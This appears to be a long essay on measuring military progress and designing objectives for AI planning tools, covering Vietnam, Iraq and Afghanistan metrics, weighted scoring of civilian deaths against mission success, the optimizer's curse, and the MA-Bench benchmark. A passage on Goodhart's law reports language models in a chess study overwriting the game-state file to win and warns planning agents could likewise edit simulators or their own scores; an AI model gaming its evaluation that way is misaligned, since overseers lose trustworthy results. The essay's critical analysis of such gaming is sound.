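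In August 2008 General James Mattis banned effects-based terms and concepts from the training and doctrine work of US Joint Forces Command, which he led. In *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, he argued that a thinking enemy adapts, and that nobody can predict how leaders or societies will react to an attack. He added that the approach demanded impossible amounts of information and encouraged headquarters to micromanage. His main example was Israel's war with Hezbollah in 2006, after which one study found that thousands of Israeli officers could not understand the terminology in their orders. Mattis kept regular assessment of progress, and he kept the effects-based approach for what he called closed systems, such as power grids and railways, where analysts can trace what happens when one part fails.

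Defenders of effects-based operations replied that Mattis had condemned his own command's version. Joint Forces Command had added computer modelling of the enemy as a network of connected systems, over the Air Force's objections, and Deptula agreed that the result was too prescriptive. Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009) also blamed how the concept was applied rather than the concept itself. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Improvisation Won't Do It*, airmen contend that naming the desired outcome first might have helped prevent the debacle in Iraq, where the US commander had planned only for major combat.

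Both sides had budgets and prestige at stake, since effects-based planning favoured air power over ground forces, and the magazine makes the Air Force's case. Their positions were closer than they sounded. Mattis also wanted commanders to ask what an attack is supposed to achieve, which is plainly useful. His objection applies most strongly to software that is supposed to calculate how a government will respond. An AI tool that picks targets by how striking them is predicted to affect an enemy's will to fight would revive the part of effects-based planning that even Deptula disliked.

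### Iraq

The 2007 decision to send more US troops to Baghdad, known as the surge, was based on an unusually clear theory. McCormick (2010), an Army major who taught at the Army's staff college, describes it as a two-step hypothesis that more troops would reduce violence and that less violence would lead Sunni and Shiite politicians to reconcile.

Violence in Iraq fell dramatically after the surge. Demand for assessments then fell too, according to Mushen and Schroden, because commanders had results to show. So the assumption that less violence would lead to political reconciliation probably got less scrutiny than the assumption that the surge would reduce violence. The fall in violence was not good evidence that Iraqi politicians had reconciled. By 2014 the United States was again sending advisers to Iraq and bombing there, this time against Islamic State, which had grown out of the main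 Sunni insurgent group. That doesn't prove that the surge failed, since US forces had left in 2011 and Iraqi leaders made their own choices afterwards.

Earlier reports had weaker measures. *Effective Operational Assessment* (Michael, 2010) discusses a Pentagon report on Iraq that the analyst Anthony Cordesman gave an overall grade of F. One of its tables counted trained and equipped Iraqi security forces without making clear whether they were ready for duty or had only taken a course. Michael would have counted the forces that met written criteria for being ready for duty.

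Some local measures worked better. Jonathan Schroden, a CNA analyst, helped Marines in Anbar province track the ratio of attacks started by friendly forces to attacks started by the enemy. Choosing when to fight is one of the few advantages insurgents usually have over a stronger army, so a rising ratio suggested that they were losing that advantage. The Marines also found it useful to count tips from Iraqi civilians, who risked their lives by giving them. Each measure was based on an argument about how insurgents win or lose, and people who knew the province interpreted the results. Neither measure would be safe as a target, because a unit could improve the ratio by launching pointless raids and get more tips by paying for rumours.

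### Afghanistan

NATO's headquarters in Kabul changed how it judged the war with almost every new commander. In early 2009 it used weighted averages of numerical measures. The head of its assessment group said of this method, "Our metrics suck." Three more systems followed in under three years.

| Commander | From | What the plan contained | How the headquarters judged progress |
|---|---|---|---|
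| Stanley McChrystal | Mid-2009 | Three lines of operation | Numbers plus commanders' written judgments |
| David Petraeus | Mid-2010 | Six lines, each with its own objectives | Mostly numbers, placed on a scale from red to green |
| John Allen | Late 2011 | Eight essential tasks | Written answers to questions, and ratings against described standards |

Each change may have been an improvement, but together they made it very hard to tell whether the war was going better in 2012 than in 2009. Software trained on these records would have the same difficulty and might mistake a change in method for a change in the war.

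The staffs had plenty of data. War on the Rocks' *Are We Winning Yet?* mentions a single drive that, in 2009, held 47 terabytes of metrics on the war. By 2011, one senior assessment officer estimated that units across the country had to report more than 2,000 different measures. Connable writes that RAND interviewed about 300 NATO officers and civilians who produced or received assessments, and none called the process useful or relevant to decisions. Many officials openly admitted making up figures that they had no reasonable way to collect. The interviews ended in early 2012, so they provide little evidence about Allen's system.

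A commander's assessments also serve both his staff, who need to know what is going wrong, and politicians at home, who are deciding whether to keep supporting the war. That helps explain why some commanders chose measures to suit a message, and Mushen and Schroden found that the reports sent to politicians were often more optimistic than the internal ones. Earlier, in Vietnam, Congressman Paul McCloskey came across a manual at the US headquarters with instructions for staff to give visiting members of Congress only favourable facts. Commanders who report bad news risk losing the troops they need to improve the situation, so better statistics won't remove the temptation to report too favourably. A developer who trains or tests a planning tool on progress reports should find out which audience the reports were written for.

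### Written reports and their weaknesses

Connable concludes that statistics should not be the main basis for judging a counterinsurgency. He wants local commanders and advisers to write down what they know and don't know, and senior leaders to rely more on those reports. His best example is a report from Phong Dinh province in February 1968. It described serious threats to the mission and recommended ways to deal with them, which no hamlet score could do. Yet in 1969 the command limited province reports to four pages to make them easier to read.

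Allen's system, which Schroden helped design, kept some structure. Subordinate commands rated each essential task on security, governance, the economy and relations with neighbouring countries. For each rating they chose one of five written descriptions, such as an area being partly secure "with moderate risk of reversion", and explained the choice in their own words. Nobody averaged the ratings. The headquarters staff separately answered seven broad questions like those Congress asked Allen, such as whether Afghan forces could secure the country. Both groups also had to name the main obstacles to progress and the risk to the mission if these remained. The first round, in January 2012, identified eleven high-risk problems. The commanders discussed the top five at a conference, where Allen issued orders.

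This was a clear advance on a red-to-green scale because readers could see where commands disagreed and why. Schroden calls it a best practice, although he is judging his own design, and his main evidence is that Allen liked it and kept using it. He acknowledges that the commands assessed their own work, that the quality of their answers varied, and that the result depended on three or four skilled people. A more basic problem was that the plan listed eight tasks and asserted, without support, that completing them would accomplish the mission. Even perfect ratings of the tasks could not test that assertion. The collapse of Afghan forces in 2021 showed that the question about them was the right one to ask.

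Written reports can mislead as much as numbers. General Westmoreland's monthly narrative assessment for September 1967 praised a "determined people" for defying the enemy and described the fighting spirit of South Vietnamese troops in one region as "good" without defining the term. Reports by successive units also tend to follow a pattern that Schroden compares to the teeth of a saw. A new unit arrives, finds conditions worse than its predecessor claimed, and reports steady improvement until it leaves, and then the next unit repeats the pattern.

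Language models weaken the old justification for reducing reports to scores, since a model can read every province report in full. But summarizing is also a form of aggregation. If 40 districts report calm and one reports that its police chief is working for the enemy, a summary that describes general calm omits the most important fact. The staff should require the tool to quote the reports that conflict with its summary and identify who wrote them.

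Local evidence collected for other purposes can provide a check on progress reports. Michael recommends the example of French Indochina, where tax records, schoolteachers and village chiefs were better guides to who governed a village. A government that can't collect taxes somewhere probably doesn't control it, even if the map shows that it does. In Bosnia, NATO analysts chose a town that the fighting had largely spared and judged how close other places were to normal by comparing them with it. That gave a vague aim a concrete standard, although a town can have open shops and full schools long before its people agree on how to share power.

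### What can be written down

A government can write down how it expects military results to produce the political one, though no formula can decide what a war is for. McCormick treats every plan as a hypothesis that may be false. If foot patrols are supposed to make people safer and so reduce violence, the staff should measure patrols, safety and violence, because more patrols might instead make the troops look like occupiers. Moten (2025), in *Military Assessment Fundamentals*, finds that the links between operations and strategic ends are still unclear in much current practice.

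For the besieged island, the theory might have four claims. The figures are invented.

| Claim | Sign that it is false | Review after |
|---|---|---|
| Convoys can unload 150,000 tons a month | Two months in a row below 120,000 tons | 2 months |
| That is enough to feed and heat the island | The island cuts the bread ration although the convoys meet their target | 2 months |
| A well-supplied island will keep fighting | Its ministers open separate talks with the enemy | 4 months |
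| The enemy will lift the siege once it sees that it can't starve the island | The enemy is still adding ships to the blockade | 6 months |

The staff has to choose in advance the signs it will use to measure progress, because people can explain almost any result afterwards. A commander can say that rising attacks show the enemy is desperate and that falling attacks show it is beaten, though the enemy may have stopped attacking a district because it already controls the area. A sign should prompt a review but not decide its outcome. For example, somebody has to judge whether an enemy that is adding ships is making one last effort before it gives up.

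A planning tool can help a great deal with the first claim and somewhat with the second. Its score should cover only those two claims, and its display should mark the other two as untested. Otherwise an officer who sees a plan score 95 out of 100 may assume it has a 95 percent chance of ending the siege. The strike totals from Iran call for the same caution, because they concerned only the first in a series of steps that the published figures didn't describe.

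Leaders sometimes have good reasons to keep an aim vague. A precise aim can split a coalition or show the enemy how little the leaders would settle for. They can still give the staff a precise, classified version. If they can't agree on one even in private, the staff should tell them that no tool can rank plans by how well they serve the aim.

The document should also name the official who may change the aim, perhaps the defence minister. The staff can replace tonnage with a better measure on its own, but only the minister can decide that ending the war by winter matters more than holding the island. The vendor should not be able to change the measure or the aim through a software update. To keep a measure from staying in use after its aim has changed, as the body count did in Vietnam, the staff can tie the tool's score to the signed aim. If the minister changes the aim or does not renew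 it by a review date, the tool should stop ranking plans until the staff has approved a new score.

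## Combining several measures into one objective

Even a precise aim usually needs several measures, and a tool that ranks plans has to combine them. Tate and Thompson's *Portfolio Selection Challenges in Defense Applications* lists "Multiple, Non-Commensurate Objectives" first among the distinctive features of defence investment decisions. Such objectives have no common unit. The rule for combining them can determine which plan ranks first even when everyone agrees on what each plan would do.

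Suppose a staff has three plans for breaking the siege of the island. Plan A bombs the enemy's port city heavily, Plan C mostly avoids the city, and Plan B falls in between. The staff scores each plan from 0 to 1 on mission success, which is the chance that the siege ends, and on restraint, which here depends only on expected civilian deaths. The most common rule is a weighted sum:

score = w × success + (1 − w) × restraint.

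| Plan | Success | Restraint | Score if w = 0.4 | Score if w = 0.5 | Score if w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

C scores highest at any weight below 0.5, and A at any weight above it. B never scores highest, even though neither A nor C is better than B on both measures, because the average of A and C is 0.55 on each measure, which beats B. A command that ran hundreds of small operations could get that average by using A half the time and C the other half, so B would be a poor choice. A government with only one siege to break can't average the two, and it might reasonably prefer B.

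Whoever sets w has to decide how much restraint to give up for a gain in success, usually before seeing the plans. Trying many weights doesn't solve the problem. *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks* (2025) explains that a weighted sum is certain to reach every reasonable compromise only if the objectives are concave, which roughly means that the best plans form an outward curve with no dents. B sits in a dent, so a planning tool that builds its list of options by running one search per weight would never show it.

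### Limits, priorities and unranked plans

A second rule puts a limit on one measure and maximises the other:

maximise success, subject to restraint ≥ 0.4.

A fails the limit and B beats C on success, so the tool picks B. Requiring at least 0.4 on both measures also leaves only B. Whoever sets the rule has to specify the worst acceptable result and what happens if no option passes. Here, none would pass if the minimum were 0.51 on both measures. As with a limit on civilian deaths, the tool gives no credit for restraint beyond the limit, so it would choose a version of B with 0.52 on success and 0.40 on restraint over the original.

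Whoever sets the limit also has to specify whether it applies on average or in each situation. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two equally likely situations and a rule that plans may break a limit at most 5 percent of the time. A cautious plan never breaks the limit in the first situation and breaks it 10 percent of the time in the second, so it passes if the rule applies to the average. If the rule applies to each situation, the planner has to stand down in the second, and the average reward falls from 0.80 to 0.55.

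Bagci and colleagues then trained several planners for air strikes in a commercial wargame. The planner without limits earned the highest reward but broke a limit in 44 percent of its test missions. A planner that limited only the average violation rate across scenarios could meet that target and still break a limit almost four times as often as allowed in one scenario. Their own method, which limits each scenario separately, kept the violation rate at or below 5 percent in every scenario and earned about as much reward as the best of the other limited planners. They also point out that a tool can get a perfect safety record by always standing down. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a plan breaks a limit no more than 5 percent of the time takes at least 59 trials without a violation, and a tool that avoids risky trials may never complete that many.

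A strict order of priority needs no weights. The tool compares plans on the most important measure and uses the next one only to break ties. It selects C if restraint comes first and A if success does. This may appeal to ministers who would never approve a weight, but computed scores almost never tie, so the lower-ranked measures rarely affect the choice. With restraint first, a plan that scores 0.901 on restraint and 0.1 on success beats one that scores 0.900 and 0.9.

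Treating small differences as ties can create a cycle in which every plan loses to another. Suppose differences in restraint of up to 0.05 count as ties, and three other plans score 0.80, 0.84 and 0.88 on restraint and 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on success. The first plan beats the second and the second beats the third on success, but the third beats the first on restraint. It is safer to keep only the plans within 0.05 of the highest restraint score and then choose the one with the highest success score, which here is the second plan.

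The tool can also leave the plans unranked and drop only those that another plan dominates. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If a fourth plan for the siege scored 0.4 on both measures, B would dominate it, so the tool would show only A, B and C. This method doesn't require weights to be set in advance, but someone still has to choose from the remaining plans, and there can be many. If 1,000 plans had random, unrelated scores, about 7 would be undominated on two measures and about 160 on five.

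An unranked list also depends on the accuracy of the forecasts behind it. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) plots the predicted survival of a high-value unit against the number of defenders, and warns that a modelling error can distort the whole curve. Commanders would then assign too few defenders, whichever point on it they chose.

### Lives and mission gains

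A weight of 0.4 looks harmless because both measures run from 0 to 1. In the siege example, restraint is 1 if the staff expects no civilian deaths and 0 if it expects 200 or more, so Plan A would kill about 160 civilians, B 100 and C 20. If D is the number of deaths at which restraint reaches 0, the weighted sum accepts this many deaths for each percentage point of success:

deaths per point = w ÷ (1 − w) × D ÷ 100.

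The rate is two deaths per point at w = 0.5 and three at w = 0.6. Suppose a developer wants the tool to cover larger battles and changes D from 200 to 1,000, leaving w at 0.4. The rate rises from 1.3 deaths per point to 6.7. Restraint becomes 0.84 for A and 0.98 for C, and A now scores higher overall, at 0.86 to C's 0.67. The tool has switched to a plan that kills 140 more civilians, even though the weight has not changed. The scale also stops at D, so with D at 200, a plan that kills 2,000 people gets the same restraint score as one that kills 200.

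The exchange rate also explains why B never wins. Moving from C to B adds 30 points of success and 80 deaths, or 2.7 deaths per point. Moving from B to A adds only 1.5 deaths per point, so anyone who applies a constant rate and accepts the first step must accept the second. But a commander might value the first 30 points more than the next 40, or think that each further death needs a stronger justification.

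Leaving restraint out gives it a weight of zero, like ship losses in the convoy example, and plan A wins. An unranked list doesn't prevent this, because A dominates both other plans once success is the only measure. Bagci and colleagues' reward gives a weight of 0.40 to the value of targets destroyed and 0.35 to the survival of crewed aircraft, subtracts some smaller terms, and has no term for harm to civilians. They describe the weights as "a modeling choice". If both main terms are shares from 0 to 1, then before the smaller terms are subtracted, destroying every target and losing every crewed aircraft scores 0.40, while staying at base scores 0.35. A separate limit on aircraft losses rules out the first outcome, but no such limit protects civilians, except those who live under closed airspace.

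### Scorecards and exploratory analysis at RAND

Paul Davis, who helped build RAND's Ivans and Sams, later worked on comparing defence options without starting from a single score. *RAND's Portfolio Analysis Tool* (Davis and Dreyer, 2009) describes a spreadsheet with a row for each option, a column for each measure and cells coloured from red to green. A reader who doubts a colour can open the results beneath it. RAND had used such scorecards since the 1970s, and an early study of Dutch water management helped to spread them. In the 2009 spreadsheet, Plan A would be dark green for success and orange for restraint, Plan C would be the reverse, and Plan B would be yellow for both.

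Davis and Dreyer allow a single overall score, but only after leaders have seen the separate measures. They note that leaders sometimes ask what it means for an option "to score 0.74 rather than 0.77". They also object that a weighted sum lets strengths make up for a fatal weakness, even though a better weapon is worth nothing if no one can deliver it to the target. Their tool therefore offers five rules for combining measures, which they apply to the same invented data. In that data, one option meets its goals on four of six results but falls below the minimum on another, while a second option meets only two goals but never falls below a minimum.

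| Rule | How it treats results | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Counts only goals fully met | Four goals, one failure |
| Weak thresholds | A result below its minimum counts as zero | Four goals, one failure |
| Rankings | Only the order of the options counts | Four goals, one failure |
| Thresholds | One result below its minimum reduces the whole measure to zero | Steadier option |
| Weakest link | The lowest result becomes the score | Steadier option |

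Choosing between these rules means judging whether success on one result can make up for failure on another. For the siege, the weakest-link rule gives A and C 0.2 each and B 0.5, so B ranks first. Bullock (2006), in *Theory of Effectiveness Measurement*, found no formal foundation for effectiveness measures and proposed using the distance from a desired end state. If the desired state is a perfect score on both measures, B again ranks first, with a straight-line distance of 0.71 compared with 0.81 for the others. However, Bullock's worked example still weights the separate attributes.

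Davis's other main contribution concerns disagreement about the weights. In a review of RAND's work on planning under uncertainty, Davis (2012) counts not knowing how to value outcomes as deep uncertainty, along with not knowing the right model or the probabilities. Analysts deal with this through exploratory analysis, in which they change many assumptions at once to find the conditions in which each option fails. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (2016) describes a related method that tested mixes of air-launched munitions against many thousands of simulated futures, each a twenty-year series of campaigns.

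Sometimes this shows that an argument about weights doesn't matter. In Davis and Dreyer's missile defence example, a planner has to cut an $18 billion programme to $9 billion. The best cut is to give up intercepting missiles just after launch, whether all four scenarios count equally or the two hardest count double. In the siege, the weights do matter, because A and C are each best for half of the possible weights. A planner who picks A or C based on the wrong weight can fall 0.7 short of the best plan, while B is never more than 0.4 short. Davis considers that kind of hedging more valuable than the last increments of "fine-tuned optimizing".

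Scorecards also have faults. A tiny difference in score can change an option's color, since 0.8 is dark green and anything just below it is light green, and someone still has to choose which measures to include. Davis, Shaver and Beck (2008), in *Improving Strategic Planning at the Department of Defense*, recommended adding political and socioeconomic criteria to narrow military ones and making it easy for leaders to change the weights. RAND used its tool in studies for the Joint Staff and the Air Force, which suggests that the tool was practical but doesn't establish that it led to better decisions.

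### Weights without a person

A leader can study a scorecard of five options, but software that searches a million plans needs an automatic rule for discarding most of them. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, which the Pentagon partly funded, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) propose a method in which people first choose the ethical measures. The software then weights each measure based on how much it varies across simulated situations, and people pick from a few options at the end.

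Akay and colleagues think casualties should get less weight if they stay high in every scenario, on the premise that a measure that hardly varies does little to separate the options. But if every plan kills 200 people, lowering the weight is unnecessary, since subtracting the same penalty from every plan leaves their order unchanged. The method also considers only how much a measure varies for a single plan, not how much it differs between plans. If one plan reliably kills 10 people and another reliably kills 200, the number hardly varies for either, but the difference in casualties may be the best reason to choose between them.

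Akay and colleagues try three formulas on a hypothetical autonomous weapon. They rank two scenarios for its use according to force protection, meaning the military advantage of engaging, and proportionality.

| Basis of the weights | Force protection | Proportionality | Preferred scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information content | 0.54 | 0.46 | First |
| Difference from an expert's expectation | 0.07 | 0.93 | Second |
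| Difference from the other measures | 0.50 | 0.50 | First |

For the first formula, let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of a measure's total variance from the two scenarios. The weight is proportional to the entropy, −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂), which is highest when the shares are equal. The formula therefore gives the most weight to measures whose variance is split evenly between the scenarios, although Akay and colleagues say such measures deserve less weight.

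The second formula gives a measure more weight the further its shares are from what a human expert expected. The expert was nearly right about force protection, so that measure gets a weight of 0.07, and a perfect prediction would have reduced it to zero. Agreement between the expert and the simulation is a strange reason to ignore a measure. With two measures, the third formula gives each a weight of 0.50 whatever the data, because both calculations reduce to the same sum.

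The result depends heavily on how each measure is scaled. The method calls for values between 0 and 1, but the example uses averages of up to 15. Halving the force protection scale changes none of the weights, yet it reverses the first formula's ranking, from 9.9 against 8.9 to 5.9 against 6.8. Akay and colleagues assume that a decision-maker has already built each measure's importance into its scale. In that case a person still decides how to trade one measure against another, but does so through the scales, where few people will look.

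They rightly conclude that the results show the importance of including human judgment. They also suggest that an autonomous system could derive such weights before deciding whether to fire, but nothing in the example supports that use. The method might do less harm if it were used to pick varied test cases for people to examine.

### Writing the weights down

One argument for explicit weights is consistency. Suppose one planning team accepts four extra civilian deaths for one more percentage point of success, while another team, in an equally important operation, rejects one extra death for the same gain. Reversing both decisions would keep the total success the same and save three lives. Neither team can notice this if neither has written down how many deaths it would accept for each point.

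Explicit weights are also open to challenge. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) publishes its weights for grading mission analyses, from +9 to −9, so planners can read and dispute them. An officer who thinks two deaths per point is too many can say so before an operation, and an investigator can find out afterwards who approved the figure.

However, a weight can imply knowledge that nobody has. If the success scores are uncertain by 0.1, a lead of 0.03 means very little, but the tool will still rank one plan first. Some values may also have no exchange rate. A commander may be unable to choose between A and C, and still be unable to choose if A's success rises from 0.90 to 0.91, even though that improvement would have settled the choice if the plans had been exactly equal in value. No value of w describes this commander's preferences, but they are not necessarily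 unreasonable.

The political objection, which Davis and Dreyer make, is that a single score depends on preferences that belong to the decision-maker and not to the analyst. A minister may approve a weight without understanding what it permits, and can later blame the formula. Ministers also have a legitimate reason not to publish the weights, since an enemy who knows the weight given to civilian deaths can work out how many civilians to keep near a launcher to deter a strike.

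These are good reasons not to make the final choice with a single weighted sum, but they don't remove the weights, so the staff should at least calculate the exchange rate and show it in deaths. It can apply limits first, as commands already do with casualty thresholds, and then show the undominated plans and the tradeoffs between them. For the siege, the commander would see that choosing B over C adds 30 points of success and about 80 civilian deaths, and that choosing A over B adds another 40 points and about 60 deaths. The commander can then decide whether either gain is worth the additional deaths without choosing a value for w.

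## Testing the objective before the tool is used

By this stage a staff has a formula, some limits and a set of exchange rates that a commander has accepted. The tool applies these to forecasts, which contain errors. A tool that searches thousands of plans will tend to pick one whose forecast is too favourable, so the staff should find out how large this error is before using the tool to plan a real operation.

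### What a larger search does to a score

The size of this effect follows from the simple model used earlier,

score = true value + error,

in which the two parts are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their variances add up to 2, so scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

The largest of 10 random draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.54, and the largest of 10,000 averages about 3.85. Multiplying these averages by 1.41 gives the winning plan's expected score, about 2.2 for 10 plans and 5.4 for 10,000.

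Because true value and error have the same distribution, each contributes s ÷ 2 on average to a winning score of s. The highest-scoring of 10 plans is therefore worth about 1.1 on average, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 about 2.7. More generally, the average share of a winning score that comes from true value is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the scores. If the errors are typically three times as large as the true differences between plans, that share is only a tenth.

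The larger search found a plan worth two and a half times as much as the smaller search's, but overstated its value by 2.7 points instead of 1.1. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this predictable overestimate the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Assuming that errors are normally distributed is optimistic, because a normal distribution almost never produces a huge error. An error of five standard deviations or more in a plan's favour would occur about once in 3.5 million plans. Simulators have bugs and gaps that can produce much larger errors far more often, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail. Suppose one plan in 1,000 happens to trigger a bug that adds 20 points to its score, however good or bad the plan is.

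| Plans searched | Value of the winner, normal errors only | Value of the winner, with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

A search over 10 plans will probably miss the bug, but a search over 10,000 will almost certainly find about ten plans that exploit it. The best-scoring of those ten will win with a score of about 22, yet it will be worth no more than the winner of a search over 10 plans. Of the four searches, the one over 100 plans does best.

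This example assumes that plans exploiting the bug are otherwise ordinary. If the bug rewards something harmful, such as sending 40 ships to a port with cranes for ten, the top-scoring plan can be much worse than one chosen at random. But if a few plans are excellent and the errors are small, a large search is well worth running, because it may find a route that no officer would have considered. The staff usually can't tell in advance which case it is in, so it has to test.

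### Goodhart's law and a game of chess

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The calculation above is a mild example, since nobody in it changes their behaviour. The effect was more severe in Vietnam, where soldiers changed what they did to raise the body count.

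Software can do the same if it can act on whatever produces its score. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told language models to win at chess against a very strong program and gave them access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, both now obsolete, sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to. In some games, o1-preview overwrote the file recording the position of the pieces to give itself a winning position, and its opponent resigned. Other models tried to cheat only after the researchers told them normal play would not work.

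Nobody had told the models to play fairly, so they arguably followed the instruction. A planning agent could follow its instruction in the same way by editing the enemy's fuel supply to win a simulated war, and the result would be of little use to the staff. An agent that runs a simulator shouldn't have permission to change the simulator's files or its own score.

Agents can also exploit a simulator's errors without changing its files. Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), a paper aimed at NATO governments, describes agents that run a simulation, study the result, adjust the variables and run it again. After thousands of runs, planners would receive "optimal, pre-validated" courses of action with the best chance of success. But a simulator that helped to choose a plan can't validate it. If the simulator has the wrong number of cranes at the port, a plan that depends on that mistake will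 succeed again in the next run.

The staff can check the winner's score on a second simulator that other people built from other data. In the example with normal errors, a winner that scored 5.4 would average only 2.7 on a second, unbiased estimate with independent errors. The staff can use the size of the drop to estimate how much the search inflated the score. But if both simulators use the same intelligence estimate of a missile's range, they share any error in it, and the second simulator can't reveal that error.

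### The long argument over combat models

Critics questioned the forecasts of combat models long before software could search through them. In *Models, Data, and War* (1975), the RAND economist J. A. Stockfisch argued that models of conventional war rested on very little tested knowledge. Figures for weapon effectiveness often came from judgment or from tests under artificial conditions, and analysts who reused them could come to treat them as facts. He wanted more field trials in which troops used the weapons in conditions closer to combat.

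The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, borrowed Stockfisch's title for a 1980 report and reached a similar view. It said that models could help officials organise their thinking about defence, but that combat was too poorly understood for the models' results to settle an argument. In 1987 the GAO examined three simulations that the Army had used in studies of air defence weapons, and found that too little had been done to compare their results with the real world.

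The US Army's analysis agency commissioned detailed databases of the Ardennes and Kursk battles of the Second World War, so that modellers could compare simulated losses and movements with real ones. In the 1990s the Pentagon adopted a formal procedure with three parts. Verification checks that a program does what its designers intended, validation checks that it represents the world well enough for its intended use, and accreditation is an official's decision to accept it for that use.

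James Hodges and James Dewar of RAND argued in 1992 that some models can never be validated, because analysts can validate a model's predictions only if they can observe the situation, collect plenty of data on it, and expect its structure to stay the same. A war over an island next year would meet almost none of these conditions. Hodges and Dewar thought a model of such a war could still be useful for keeping track of supplies, or for showing that a plan works even under assumptions that favour the enemy. Neither use depends on the model accurately predicting the plan's chance of success.

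These responses mostly concern the forecast, but a plan's score can also be wrong because the objective is wrong. A perfect simulator of the Mekong Delta in 1969 would have predicted the 9th Division's body count correctly, and a tool that used it to maximise the count would still have recommended Operation Speedy Express. Accrediting the simulator would have given that recommendation more authority.

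### MA-Bench: grading the analysis before the plan

Errors can arise during mission analysis, before any simulation starts. MA-Bench, published in October 2026, tests how well language models do this step. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues built ten fictional crises with real countries and geography. For each, a model receives ten to twelve documents, such as orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes, and writes a mission analysis of up to 3,000 words.

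Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the ten crises. Each requirement has a weight and describes either something a good analysis should contain or a specific mistake it should avoid.

| Kind of requirement | Weight |
|---|---|
| Critically important | +9 |
| Important | +5 |
| Slightly important | +2 |
| Harmful mistake | −5 |
| Critically harmful mistake | −9 |

The formula is

score = (weight of requirements met − weight of mistakes made) ÷ weight of all positive requirements.

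Suppose a rubric has three requirements worth 9, 5 and 2 points, and one mistake that subtracts 9. An analysis that meets the first two requirements and avoids the mistake scores 14 ÷ 16, or 0.875. One that meets all three but makes the mistake scores 7 ÷ 16, or about 0.44.

In the real test, a mistake lowers the score far less, because the positive weights in an average scenario add up to about 720. A critically harmful mistake, such as presenting a moderately confident judgment about who carried out an attack as confirmed fact, lowers the score by only about 0.01. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues define critically harmful mistakes as ones that partial credit must not offset, but in a weighted sum, meeting one more critically important requirement fully offsets such a mistake. They partly compensate by reporting the number of mistakes separately, and they warn that a mistake could matter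 more to a commander than its weight suggests.

Of the twenty models tested, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 did best, with 62 percent of the items right and a weighted score of 0.574. The lowest weighted score was 0.302. Results depended heavily on how much inference a requirement needed.

| What the requirement needed | Share met, sixteen main models |
|---|---|
| A fact stated in one document | 58% |
| A conclusion drawn from several facts | 49% |
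| A judgment that no document stated | 33% |

In one scenario, the staff protects Cuban civilians and also prepares for regime change in case it is ordered later. A good analysis should include the risk that these preparations could make the protection look like a pretext for invasion. Models often had all the facts needed to identify this risk but failed to do so.

About 60 percent of the failures to meet a positive requirement were plain omissions, and under 2 percent involved incorrect or unsupported content. These shares come from an automatic keyword search that left 28 percent of the failures unclassified, so the true share of omissions may be higher. In one analysis, Claude Opus 5 made three citations to the paragraph that named seven partner governments, but called them only "willing regional partners". An officer checking the citations would find nothing wrong, but the staff would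 still not know which embassies to call.

Of the planning steps, models did best on constraints, meeting 72 percent of the requirements, but a planning tool would still be missing more than a quarter of the limits it needs. They met only 39 percent of the requirements for proposing military objectives and criteria for comparing plans. A command that has a language model draft the criteria, and another program search for the plan that best meets them, is relying on one of the steps that the models do less well.

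Another language model, GPT-5.6, graded the analyses without seeing the source documents. Four trained planners graded 190 items to check it. Its grades matched the planners' majority on 78 percent of the items that had one, about as often as the planners agreed with one another. It was less reliable on critically harmful mistakes, which the planners found in 9 percent of the cases in that sample and the model reported in 45 percent. Confusing wording caused some of the disagreement, and the team corrected thirteen items before the main test. Even so, the reported average of three to five mistakes per analysis is less trustworthy than the pass rates.

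Most of the team works for Scale AI, which sells planning tools. According to Scale AI's *Thunderforge*, its partner Anduril is connecting Scale AI's language-model software to its own simulations for that programme. A test on which ordinary language models do poorly could help sell a more elaborate system. But the team published the documents, requirements and graded analyses, so competitors can look for bias.

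The more serious gap is the lack of a human baseline. The planners graded analyses but didn't write any, because writing one takes a planning team a week or more. Without human scores, we can't tell whether 62 percent is worse than an average staff would score or better than most would. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't shown that a higher score means a better mission analysis.

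Without the word limit, models that wrote more tended to score higher. The rank correlation between length and score was 0.70, compared with 0.26 under the limit. A developer who trained a model on this rubric without a limit would probably get very long analyses. Now that the requirements are public, developers could also train models on them, and scores would then rise faster than the models' ability to analyse a new crisis.

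### The claim of 36 percent faster planning

A web page for Scale AI's e-book *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* advertises cutting "strategic and operational planning time by 36%". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), citing Breaking Defense, gives a narrower version, in which a leading defence research organisation found that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 percent faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups.

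No report of the original test appears to be public. The summary omits the names of the organisation and the tool, the number of teams, the problem they worked on and how quality was judged. It also promotes the same e-book, so the two accounts probably come from a single source.

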